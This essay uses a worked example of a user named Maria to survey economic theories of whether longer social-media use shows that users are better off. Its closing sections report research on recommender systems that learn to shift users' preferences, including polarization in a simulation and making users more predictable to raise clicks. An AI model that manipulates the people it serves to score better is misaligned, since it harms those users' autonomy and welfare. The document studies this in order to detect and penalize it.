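Someone who rejects the long-run criterion could say that Maria's afternoon preferences have no special authority. In the afternoon she isn't tired and having fun, as she will be at 11 p.m., so she may give too little weight to the fun. O'Donoghue and Rabin concede that welfare comparisons are "in principle problematic" when a person's preferences at different times disagree.

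Their case for the plan is that the selves are not evenly divided, because each wants to watch late only on her own night. In the earlier example, the late hour gives Maria 10 units and later takes away 12. At 11 p.m. she gains 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 units by watching tonight. But she doesn't want to watch on later nights, each of which she values at 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4. Even at 11 p.m., she would accept a block on late viewing that began immediately and lasted at least three nights, since she would give up 1.6 units and gain at least 2.8. She would want to remove the block only on its last two nights.

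Some economists would recommend a change only if no self objects. O'Donoghue and Rabin think this is too strong, because one self can veto a change that almost all the others want. Gruber and Köszegi argue that if people voted today on a tax that started tomorrow, they would vote according to their long-run preferences, because $\beta$ discounts every day from tomorrow onwards by the same factor. They also show that a small tax would help every self. Tonight's self loses almost nothing by cutting her use slightly, because she was close to indifferent about the last few minutes, and she gains noticeably from the restraint of all the selves who follow.

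The case for mild restraint, such as a short pause before the next video, doesn't depend on treating the plan as the standard, but the case for larger restrictions does, because they take away minutes that the self at 11 p.m. values. The number of selves also depends on how long "now" lasts, and Gruber and Köszegi describe the choice of period as a serious difficulty. They used a month because their data were monthly, but for someone scrolling a feed, "now" may be the next ten minutes.

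### When plans are too strict

Plans can also be mistaken because they leave things out. Suppose Maria limits herself to 1 hour a day, which is right for an ordinary evening when $\xi - p$ is 1, $\eta$ is −1 and temptation is 25 cents. The limit then saves her about 3 cents an evening. On some evenings an old friend is online and $\xi - p$ is 2, so she would rightly want 2 hours. The limit costs her about 47 cents on those evenings, even after counting the slight overuse it prevents. If such evenings come more often than one in 16, she is better off with no limit.

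Defenders of the long-run criterion can reply that Maria always planned to spend one hour normally and two if her friend was there, and that the mistake was to set a limit without that exception. Allcott and colleagues call this the tradeoff between commitment and flexibility. People come to regret a limit that they can't relax, and may abandon it, but one that they can override at once hardly restrains them. Allcott and colleagues suggest making people wait a few minutes for an extension. If temptation fades quickly, Maria, deciding now about use a few minutes later, will choose much as she would have in advance, except that she now knows her friend is online.

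A strict limit doesn't necessarily show what someone wants, either. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a person has to write a paper over a weekend and would ideally do it on Saturday. She knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, so she writes it on Friday night, even though it will turn out worse. Likewise, Maria might delete an app that she would happily use for half an hour a day, because she knows that half an hour would become two hours. Someone who took the deletion as her judgement of the app would underestimate its value to her.

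Not everyone who reverses a choice wants to be prevented from doing so. Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), in *Temptation*, describe an experiment by the economist Marco Casari in which people chose between $100 and a later payment of $110. About 65% preferred the later payment when both were far off and the earlier one when it was near. Of those people, 61.5% accepted a free chance to commit to waiting, but only 17.9% would give up $2 for it. The others may have been naive, wanted to keep their options open, or not seen the reversal as a mistake. A gap between plan and behaviour is therefore stronger evidence of harm when the person is willing to pay to close it.

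### Temptation without two selves

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, avoid having to choose between selves. In their theory a person has one unchanging set of preferences, which covers menus of options as well as the options themselves. Their example is someone who prefers a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger at noon. In the morning she may pick a vegetarian restaurant so that the hamburger isn't on the menu. The value of a menu $A$ is

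$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

where $u$ is how she ranks options when she can commit to one, and $v$ is how tempting each option is. She picks the option with the highest $u + v$. The last term brings in the most tempting thing on the menu, whether or not she picks it.

Suppose that for Maria, a book has $u = 10$ and $v = 0$, and the feed has $u = 6$ and $v = 3$. With only the book in reach, her evening is worth 10. With her phone beside her she still reads, since $u + v$ is 10 for the book and 9 for the feed, but her evening is worth only 10 − 3 = 7 because resisting takes effort. If a redesign raises the feed's temptation, $v$, to 5, she gives in, and her evening is worth 6.

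The feed did most of its damage to Maria before she watched anything. In the model that Allcott and colleagues use, temptation harms her only if it changes how much she watches, so their triangle leaves out the strain of resisting. *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018) provides some evidence that this strain matters. In its experiment, participants were tempted to read a story during a tedious task, and about a quarter to a third of them preferred not to have the story available even though they expected to resist it. The advance-choice test can detect this harm, since Maria would reject the redesign even if she expected never to open the app.

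Welfare is also clearer in this theory. Gul and Pesendorfer argue that if a person is a series of selves, removing an option is a clear improvement only when every self gains. In their theory she is a single person, and she is better off without a temptation she didn't want. If asked why $u$ should count for more than $v$, they would answer that nobody has to rank the two, because the choice of menu already takes both into account.

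But menu choices can't show which account is right. In *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, Dekel and Lipman (2012) prove that any set of menu choices that fits a version of Gul and Pesendorfer's theory in which temptation varies unpredictably from day to day also fits a model with changing selves. To tell the two apart, we have to observe what people do when the temptation is in front of them. The basic theory also may not suit feeds, because it assumes that only the most tempting option matters, so a thousand fairly tempting clips are no harder to resist than one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptation might instead accumulate as the menu grows, but they set that case aside.

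All of these economists assume that people have a settled plan. Allcott and colleagues caution that teenagers may not yet have worked out how much time they want to spend on social media in the long run. If a 13-year-old has never thought about how she wants to spend her evenings, she has no plan for the feed to disrupt. If she makes her first plan after a year of scrolling and decides that three hours a day is about right, she will pass every test based on advance choice, even if the feed is why she thinks so.

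## Why longer use cannot show whether a user is better off

A platform would have to know Maria's plans to respect them, but its log records only what she does. Kleinberg and colleagues study a platform in this position. Its only goal is to make its users happy, but it judges their happiness by how long they stay. The researchers compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

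### Two systems, one session

In the model, Maria watches items one after another, and two systems in her mind share control over when she stops. The reflective system looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all, and its preferences count as hers. The impulsive system responds only to the item she has just watched. If the item appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Four quantities describe her situation:

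- Value, $v$, is what an average item is worth to her reflective system while she still wants to watch.
- Span, $q$, is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- Pull, $p$, is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive system. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
- The outside option, $W$, is what she would get by spending the time on something else.

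A session has two phases. While Maria wants to be there, she gains $v - W$ per item, and this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until an item fails to grab her. This second phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average and costs her $W$ per item. Adding the two gives

$$\text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

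If the utility would be negative, she doesn't open the app.

Suppose $W = 1$, $v = 1.5$, $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0$ (the numbers are invented). Maria watches 5 items on average and gains 2.5. The platform then tries some changes.

| | Span $q$ | Pull $p$ | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Content that interests her for longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
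| Content with more pull | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Still more pull | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen her average session from 5 items to 6, but one makes her better off and the other makes her worse off.

If the platform keeps adding pull, it sees steady progress until sessions reach 7.5 items. At that point the app is worth nothing to her, and a little more pull makes her quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when content varies only in its pull, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. This would explain why people who delete their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

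Quitting protects Maria only if she knows roughly what a visit is worth to her. Suppose the true pull is 0.8 but she believes it is 0.6. She expects to gain 1.0 from each visit but loses 1.5, so she will keep opening the app until she corrects her estimate.

### Chips and salad

A platform cannot set value, span or pull directly. It chooses features it can observe, such as topic or video length, and each choice brings some combination of the three. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of available combinations the "content manifold". The platform changes these features to lengthen sessions, but it cannot observe the value, span or pull that result. Depending on which combinations are available, this can lead to content that is better for the user, like a better salad, or to content that is harder to stop consuming, like more tempting chips.

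More pull may leave a user better off if the more gripping content is also better. Suppose that in Maria's feed every extra 0.1 of pull comes with an extra 0.08 of value. At a pull of 0.5 she again watches 6 items, but now she gains 3.5, more than from any feed in the table. As pull rises further, her sessions keep growing but her utility falls, and she gains nothing once they reach nearly 11 items.

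Engagement can also mislead when there is no pull. Suppose a furniture restorer stretches a short course into a long one, so that span rises to 0.9 and value falls to 1.2. Maria now watches 10 items instead of 5 and gains 2.0 instead of 2.5. Each video is still worth more to her than the alternative, so she has no self-control problem, but she would have preferred the short course. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the feed with the longest sessions isn't the best one for the user, it has either more pull than the best one, or a longer span and lower value.

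They also show that maximizing engagement works well if no content has much pull and all of it has about the same value. A platform can't tell from session lengths alone whether these conditions hold, and neither can a well-meaning outsider, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that re-ranks the feed using the same behaviour.

### What else a platform could measure

Behaviour other than longer use can help show whether a user is better off. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, a likely reason is that the impulsive system is keeping users there. A platform can also suggest a break. People who still want to watch will carry on, but those kept there by the impulsive system may leave.

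It can also ask Maria how many items she wanted to watch. If she says 5 and the log shows 6, then $p/(1-p) = 1$ and the pull is 0.5. But this question would not detect the padded course, because she wanted to watch all 10 items in it.

Satisfaction surveys can mislead when analysts compare long and short sessions within one version of a feed. The feed with a pull of 0.5 cut Maria's average utility to 1.5. Within that feed, her 10-item sessions are worth about 2.6 on average and her 5-item sessions only 0.8, because very long sessions are mostly those in which she had a lot she wanted to see. An analyst who found that satisfaction rises with session length might conclude that longer sessions are good for her, although the change that lengthened them made her worse off. Comparing satisfaction across versions of the feed is safer, preferably with users assigned to versions at random.

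### Ranking by what users say they want

A platform could go further and rank posts by users' own statements about what they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested how much these statements differ from Twitter's engagement ranking. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

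Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed does. The extra time therefore came with almost no overall improvement in ratings, and with lower ratings for political tweets.

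Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Considered answers can therefore be as partisan as clicks, although this doesn't make them a worse measure of what the reader prefers. With only twenty tweets to choose from, there may also have been few civil ones from opponents.

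A newer audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared the feeds of 715 American X users in autumn 2024 with their general values, such as caring or tradition. People's values correlated positively with those expressed by the accounts they followed (0.30), but negatively with those the algorithm promoted (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans. Replies may partly explain the mismatch. People's likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies did not, since people often reply to argue. Yet X's published formula gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. Such a mismatch also isn't necessarily harmful, because someone who values caring above all may still open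 X to read jokes.

Neither audit gave people a different feed to see whether they were better off with it. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, came closer. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read news articles and how much they would ideally want to, and trained models to predict both answers. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random. The table compares the first two groups, using the 2,504 people for whom the two predictions picked different articles. All ratings are on a seven-point scale.

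| | Article they wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal recommendation also said they would pay about a fifth more for the service. So choosing between the rankings by engagement would have left people feeling less well off, as the model predicts for content with pull.

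The study's title claims slightly more than its data support. Participants enjoyed the ideal articles less, and enjoyment is part of welfare on all of the economists' accounts. A question about being "better off" may lead people to give less weight to fun and more to self-improvement (the ideal ranking favoured personal finance tips over a paternity scandal). Everyone had to read the recommended article, even those who had declined it. Khambatta and colleagues found that this choice made no difference to the main results, but on a real app most people would have skipped the ideal article and got nothing from it. One article also can't show whether someone would still welcome such a feed after a month.

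Surveys have practical limits too. A platform can ask about only a tiny share of posts, and people may give answers that make them look good. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid the second problem by asking 20 young adults to design a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants chose more accurate and more varied news than an engagement-maximizing feed offered. Their choices may show what they sincerely value, or what they think other people should read.

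### Letting users choose the algorithm

If single answers are unreliable, perhaps people could try several feeds and keep the best, as users of the social network Bluesky already can. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) describes Bluesky's custom feeds as the first large-scale case of outsiders supplying a platform's ranking algorithms, though it adds that the system depends heavily on hobbyists' unpaid work. Users' choice of feed would be good evidence about their welfare if they could recognize which one serves them best.

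Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether people respond to differences between algorithms. The 284 participants chose repeatedly from lists of lotteries paying $0, $5 or $10. The first algorithm ordered the lists by each person's own attitude to risk. The second also favoured lotteries that cost the platform less. Schleef told participants that there were two algorithms but not how they differed. People chose lotteries worth $0.70 less on average with the second algorithm. They did respond to the difference, because they took the top item 21.3% of the time with the second algorithm and 44.6% with the first.

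After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants could spend up to $1 to raise their chance of getting the one they preferred for the last ten rounds. On average they paid $0.14 for the better one, but the amount was almost unrelated to how much it had helped them. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because Schleef set the price so high that nobody could expect to earn it back. Participants who understood the stakes perfectly would all have paid nothing, so their payments wouldn't have tracked their gains either. The experiment does show that the amounts people paid were not careful estimates of benefit. The lotteries also didn't tempt participants, whereas Maria would have to judge a real feed's algorithm while it was tempting her, which is probably harder.

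The way people express a choice also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants who were interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed, while 29% preferred the baseline. Those who filled in a structured form instead were split almost evenly. When users don't benefit from a settings page, the reason may therefore be the page more than what they want.

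### How far ahead a user must look to steer a feed

Maria could also try to train her existing feed by skipping what she doesn't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out when this is worthwhile for her. In this model, which builds on that of Kleinberg and colleagues, her reflective system decides whether to start an item and her impulsive system determines how long she stays with it.

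Suppose a tempting item gives Maria 8 units of reward and a better one gives 10, but the tempting one holds her for longer. The algorithm maximizes viewing time, and so many other users like the tempting kind that it offers her that first. If she accepts, she gets 8 now and 8 every time afterwards. If she refuses, she gets nothing now but 10 from then on. Refusing pays only if she gives each recommendation more than 0.8 times the weight of the one before it. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, which is roughly the number of recommendations ahead that she takes into account. It has to exceed

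$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_a$ is the reward from the tempting item and $r_b$ the reward from the better one. Here the threshold is 10/2 = 5. If Maria's horizon is shorter, she accepts the tempting items and the algorithm goes on supplying them, even though she knows what she would prefer.

The threshold rises to 10 if the tempting item is worth 9, and falls to 2 if it is worth 5. Steering is therefore hardest when she loses least from each poor recommendation. This is somewhat reassuring, but small losses add up over thousands of videos.

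A button for signalling lack of interest makes it easier for Maria to steer the algorithm, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If the tempting item holds her twice as long as the better one and the nuisance of pressing the button amounts to 1 unit, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.5. She can now show that she wants something else without giving up the tempting item entirely. These results assume that she knows how rewarding each kind of content is and that the algorithm interprets her behaviour correctly.

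Users also make the log harder to interpret when they steer their recommendations. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in an online experiment that people change their behaviour when they believe it will improve their recommendations. If Maria doesn't want ten more gossip videos, she may skip one she would have enjoyed, and the log will record only that she skipped it.

### If the feed changes the user

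Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats users as static and that habit formation may contribute heavily to overuse. Because the model holds tastes fixed, it always counts a longer span as a gain. Suppose six months of furniture videos raise Maria's span from 0.80 to 0.83. Her utility in the model rises from 2.5 to 3.0, whether she discovered a craft she loves or the feed narrowed her interests until little else appealed to her. Surveying her after the six months wouldn't settle whether she is better off, because she would answer with the tastes she has by then.

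The outside option can change as well. Suppose Maria has spent so many evenings on the app that she has lost touch with friends, and $W$ has fallen from 1 to 0.8. With the original feed, her utility from a session rises from 2.5 to 3.5, because the five items are still worth 7.5 to her in total but the same time spent elsewhere is now worth 4 instead of 5. If asked, she could truthfully say that she would mind losing the app more than she would have in January, and the platform might take her answer as a sign that its feed had improved.

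## The view that only consistent choices count

The long-run criterion gives what Maria wants when she plans her evening priority over what she wants when she is still watching at midnight. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) judge welfare without favouring either. They follow her choices where these agree and draw no conclusion where they conflict, rather than looking for true preferences behind the choices.

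### Options and the conditions around them

In their framework, a choice situation consists of a set of options and an ancillary condition. An ancillary condition is a circumstance that may affect what a person picks but isn't relevant to judging the result, such as the time of the choice, how the options are presented, or which option is the default.

To tell features of an option from ancillary conditions, Bernheim and Rangel imagine someone else choosing on the person's behalf. If a planner has to give Maria a red car or a green one, the colour means the same to her whoever decides, so it belongs to the option. If she would have chosen at midnight, that has no bearing on the planner's choice, so the time is an ancillary condition.

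A feed's design is only partly an ancillary condition. Autoplay influences which videos Maria picks, but it also saves her from pressing a button, which would be pleasant even if a friend had picked the videos. An analyst should count that convenience as part of the option and treat only the rest of autoplay's influence as ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line in different places.

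### Which comparisons survive

Option $x$ beats option $y$, written $x\,P^*\,y$, if the person never picks $y$ when $x$ is available. Suppose Maria chooses as follows on two versions of her feed.

| Options | Chronological feed | Feed with autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries or clips | Documentaries | Clips |
| Documentaries or nothing | Documentaries | Documentaries |
| Clips or nothing | Clips | Clips |
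| All three | Documentaries | Clips |

She always picks a video over nothing, so documentaries and clips both rank above nothing, and blocking the app would leave her worse off. Neither kind of video ranks above the other. If, on both feeds, she also picked clips without adverts over the same clips with adverts, the clips without adverts would rank higher, and adding adverts would count as a harm.

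Adding money to the options makes the ranking more informative. Suppose she would need at least 30 cents to choose clips over documentaries on the chronological feed, and at least 20 cents to choose documentaries over clips under autoplay. Then under both designs she would choose documentaries plus 25 cents over clips, and clips plus 35 cents over documentaries. Moving her from documentaries to clips leaves her somewhere between 20 cents better off and 30 cents worse off. This range is narrower when the design affects her choices less.

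$P^*$ is the only ranking that meets three requirements. First, the ranking can't be circular. If documentaries beat clips, clips beat watching nothing and watching nothing beat documentaries, then another option would beat whichever of the three Maria picked, yet she has to pick one. Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018), in *Behavioral Public Economics*, add the other two requirements. The ranking should agree with choices that never conflict, and it should never place another available option above one that someone picked in a situation the analyst accepts as a guide.

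It also means that, as long as all of Maria's choices count, nobody can show that a redesign of her feed hurt her if it left her options unchanged. Suppose the company replaces the chronological feed with autoplay but offers the same videos, and Maria moves from documentaries to clips. She picked each when the other was available, so neither ranks above the other. Bernheim and Rangel show that the welfare effect of changing only an ancillary condition is always ambiguous.

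### When a choice doesn't count

An analyst can get further by discarding some choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices made by someone who misperceived the options because of inattention, poor memory, a wrong forecast or slow learning. Their example is an American visitor to Britain who looks only left before stepping into the road, despite knowing that traffic comes from the right. Stepping into the road doesn't show what the visitor wants.

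Bernheim and Taubinsky turn this into a two-part definition of a mistake. The person must choose differently in some other situation, and their understanding of the options and outcomes must conflict with the available information, which Bernheim and Taubinsky call "characterization failure". Both parts are needed because someone who chooses differently may simply see things differently in different settings, and someone who misunderstands the options may still make the right choice. When only one of two conflicting choices rests on a misunderstanding, that one is the mistake.

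An analyst can find misunderstandings by asking factual questions with checkable answers. Suppose Maria opens the clips expecting to watch for 10 minutes and watches for an hour, while her forecasts for documentaries are accurate. The analyst can discard her choices under autoplay, and her remaining choices favour documentaries. If she expects to watch clips for an hour and does, the analyst keeps both sets of choices. The analyst could also show her the missing fact, for instance that her last ten sessions averaged an hour, and see whether she still picks clips. But Bernheim and Taubinsky warn that when an experimenter points out people's inconsistencies, they may give the answer they think the experimenter wants.

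Temptation alone does not make a choice a mistake. When Maria watches past her planned bedtime, her mistake may have been to undervalue the fun when she made the plan. Bernheim and Taubinsky find little general evidence that people misunderstand their options in the moment, and suggest that support for the long-run criterion may come from successful workaholics imposing their own values on others.

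Bernheim and Rangel make an exception for addictive drugs. In earlier work, they cited evidence that repeated use disrupts a system in the brain that forecasts rewards, so that sights and places associated with the drug lead people to overestimate how rewarding it will be. Choices made around those cues are therefore based on bad information. This evidence is specific to addictive substances, and anyone who wants to extend it to the buzz of a notification would have to show that the buzz also makes people overestimate the reward.

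Asking Maria in advance which feed she wants, as Allcott and colleagues propose, doesn't settle the matter either. Her answer is another choice made ahead of time, like her plans, so if planning distorts her judgement, it distorts her answer too.

### If the feed hides what it does

A secret ranking formula isn't enough to disqualify Maria's choices. She can know what an hour of clips is like without knowing why the feed offered them, just as she can choose a novel without knowing how the bookshop arranges its tables. Not knowing what the hour will do to her is different. If tonight's clips will make her want more clips next month and she overlooks that effect, she may choose wrongly.

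The definition of a mistake has a gap. A misunderstanding counts only if it conflicts with information the person had. If a platform tells its users nothing, and its effects are too slow for them to notice, they have no information to misread, so under this definition they make no mistake.

One possible repair comes from the framework itself, because Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options partly by the information available about them. Clips whose effects Maria doesn't know are therefore a different option from clips she knows will change her tastes, and choosing the former is no evidence that she would accept the latter. To find out whether she would, someone would have to measure the effect, tell her about it and let her choose again.

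Telling her might not be enough. The participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, who foresaw their habits but largely ignored them, would pass a factual quiz, much as the visitor to Britain would pass one about traffic. An analyst who wanted to discard their choices would need evidence that they overlooked the habit, since they may have thought about it and not cared.

Where such evidence is missing, Bernheim and Rangel would label doubtful situations "provisionally suspect" and check whether excluding them changes the conclusions. *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, lists five things that make choices a less reliable guide to people's interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and tradeoffs over time. A new user of an autoplaying feed is likely to face most of these. Bernheim and Rangel would regard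 young children's decisions as inherently suspect, and they suggest substituting the choices of similar people who decide more reliably. It is hard to say who those people would be for a child who developed their tastes while using the feed.

### When people adjust their tastes to the feed

In the example so far, Maria's outlook stays the same and only her surroundings vary. In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, people partly choose their outlook, or "worldview", which determines how they judge their experiences. When Maria considers a new outlook, she judges the life it would bring partly by the outlook she has now and partly by the one she would have then. In a simple case, the value she puts on adopting a new outlook and doing $x$ is

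$$(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{new}}(x) + \lambda\,u_{\text{now}}(x)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on her present outlook. A person with a low $\lambda$ has what Bernheim and colleagues call a flexible mindset.

Say that Maria can be curious or easygoing, and that an evening's viewing gives her these amounts of enjoyment (again invented):

| | Curious outlook | Easygoing outlook |
|---|---|---|
| Documentaries | 10 | 4 |
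| Clips | 3 | 8 |

She starts out curious, with $\lambda = 0.5$. While the feed offers both documentaries and clips, she has no reason to change, because documentaries give her 10 and becoming easygoing and watching clips is worth only 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5 to her. Then the feed stops offering documentaries. Staying curious now gives her only 3 an evening, which is less than 5.5, so she becomes easygoing. Bernheim and colleagues prove that when only one activity is available, people in the model immediately adopt the outlook under which they value it most, provided they give their future outlook any weight.

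Even if the documentaries come back, Maria keeps watching clips. Clips now give her 8, while becoming curious again and watching documentaries is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. By her old outlook, the feed cut the value of her evenings from 10 to 3, but by her new one, her evenings are worth 8 and the documentaries would give her only 4. Carroll and colleagues later used this model to simulate users whose tastes a recommender system can shift.

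We can apply Bernheim and Rangel's ranking here by treating the outlook from which Maria chooses as the ancillary condition. Her options are then two packages, being curious with documentaries or being easygoing with clips. With $\lambda = 0.5$, Maria prefers the package that matches her current outlook, so the ranking places neither above the other. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the curious Maria still prefers her own package, by 10 to 7. The easygoing Maria now prefers the curious package too, because becoming curious again is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 to her, against 8 for staying as she is. By this ranking, then, losing the documentaries made her worse off.

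In this example the verdict holds whenever $\lambda$ is below one-third, so adapting to a poorer feed doesn't always hide the loss. It does hide the loss in people whose minds are hard to change, and the same people won't return to their old tastes when the old options come back.

The conference paper *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* would also count as evidence whether people identify with the changes in their preferences. Maria might enjoy her clips and still wish she were as curious as she used to be. That would be a reason to favour her old outlook, though a feed that changed her tastes may also have changed which tastes she is glad to have.

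### No verdict where it matters most

Critics can object that this approach fails in the cases where people suspect manipulation. A company that steers Maria from documentaries to clips does it by changing what she picks, and that change removes the comparison between the two. If the chronological feed were the only one, documentaries would rank above clips. By this standard, a company could protect almost any product from criticism by finding one screen on which people choose it.

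Adding choice situations can only remove comparisons from $P^*$, and Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices might be almost useless as a guide if analysts admitted every conceivable situation. They would leave out situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". They explain how to recognize confusion but give no separate test for manipulation, so anyone hoping to detect manipulation with the ranking would first have to detect it some other way.

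The problem grows with time. Suppose Maria discounts everything after today by a factor of 0.95 and is otherwise patient. If all her choices count, a benefit 30 days away ranks above another benefit on the same day only if it is about 4.4 times as large. This is because someone could lead her to the smaller benefit through a long series of small temptations, each of which she would accept when it came. Bernheim and Rangel say that with periods as short as a day, the ranking may be useful for short-term procrastination but not for retirement. Changes in taste that take months are closer to the retirement case. Bernheim and Rangel can rank more options if they count only choices that settle the whole course of action at once. In a standard saving problem, the best course is then the one she would pick on the first day, so their approach comes close to the long-run criterion.

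They defend leaving these cases unresolved on the grounds that an economist who has only conflicting choices to go on should not pretend to know more. If Maria understands both kinds of video and picks each in turn, anyone who calls the clips a loss is relying on their own opinion of how to spend an evening. Counting how often she picks each wouldn't help. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that if confusing conditions are more common than clear ones, the rare choices may be the better guide. Maria makes most of her viewing choices on feeds built for engagement, so a count would favour whatever those feeds promote.

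This defence is convincing about Maria's welfare, but it doesn't clear the company, since a range from 20 cents better off to 30 cents worse off includes harm. It also doesn't help a regulator decide whether autoplay should be on by default. The regulator would need evidence that users misunderstand how autoplay affects their evenings, or a reason to object to the company's influence that doesn't depend on whether Maria ends up worse off.

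## The proposal to penalize preference shifts

When a redesign moves Maria from documentaries to clips, we can't tell from Bernheim and Rangel's ranking whether it hurt her. Some AI alignment researchers look at how the feed influences her rather than whether she is better off. They would train the system with a shift penalty, which lowers its score when her preferences depart from a baseline they trust. Designers can use this penalty without first deciding which tastes are good for people.

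### Why a recommender gains by changing tastes

Suppose Maria has a 40% chance of clicking on any furniture video and a 30% chance of clicking on any gossip video. Ten gossip videos would give her a taste for gossip and raise that chance to 60%. (The numbers are invented.) Over the next 100 recommendations, furniture would get 40 clicks on average. Gossip would get 3 clicks from the first ten videos and 54 from the other ninety, or 57 in all. A long-horizon system that has learned this pattern from other users will show her gossip. A myopic system will keep showing her furniture because it is more likely to get the next click.

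To do this, the long-horizon system needs only data in which early gossip leads to many later clicks, not any concept of a preference. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why some tastes bring in more engagement than others: a platform may have more content to suit them, and people with strong tastes engage more than people with mild ones. They also acknowledged in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

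Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) raised this worry slightly earlier, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They pointed out that a system rewarded for predicting clicks can improve either by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict. It can do the latter by changing people's interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. In news recommendation, they regard changing the audience as a form of cheating.

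Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) named the problem "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. By their test, a system exploits user tampering if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. They trained a simulated system to recommend 30 political posts in a row. The simulation assumed that left-wing and right-wing users became fonder of their own side's posts whenever they saw posts from the other side. With left-wing users, the system used roughly the first quarter of the sequence to infer their preferences. In the next quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

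Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarization into their simulated users, so the simulation can't show that real feeds polarize anyone. It shows that a standard learning method can find and use such an effect where one exists, even when doing so gains few extra clicks. A simple rule that recommended posts at random for the first third of the sequence, then stuck with whichever source had done best, got a similar number of clicks.

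### Predicting what a new feed would do

Carroll and colleagues want designers to estimate a feed's effect on preferences before they release it. They start from records of slates, which are the lists of items that users saw, and of the item that each user chose. A vector $u_t$ represents Maria's preferences at step $t$, another vector $x$ represents an item, and the item's value to her is $u_t \cdot x$. They assume that her choices follow the rule

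$$P(x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta\, u_t \cdot x}$$

where $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate made up of items like $x$, and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she values. Suppose half the slate is worth 1 to her and half is worth 0. With $\beta = 1$ she picks a valuable item 73% of the time, and with $\beta = 4$ she does so 98% of the time. Predictable users therefore get more value from the same slate, and a system that maximizes this value gains by making users predictable.

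A neural network estimates Maria's preferences at the next step from her history. The rule turns that estimate into a prediction of her next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the choices people made. To forecast the effect of a new feed, the designers use the network to simulate Maria's choice from each slate the feed produces, adding that choice to her history before the next slate. Repeating this many times gives a range of ways her preferences might change. Since the old feed may already have changed her tastes, a separate network works backwards from her later choices to estimate what she liked when she joined.

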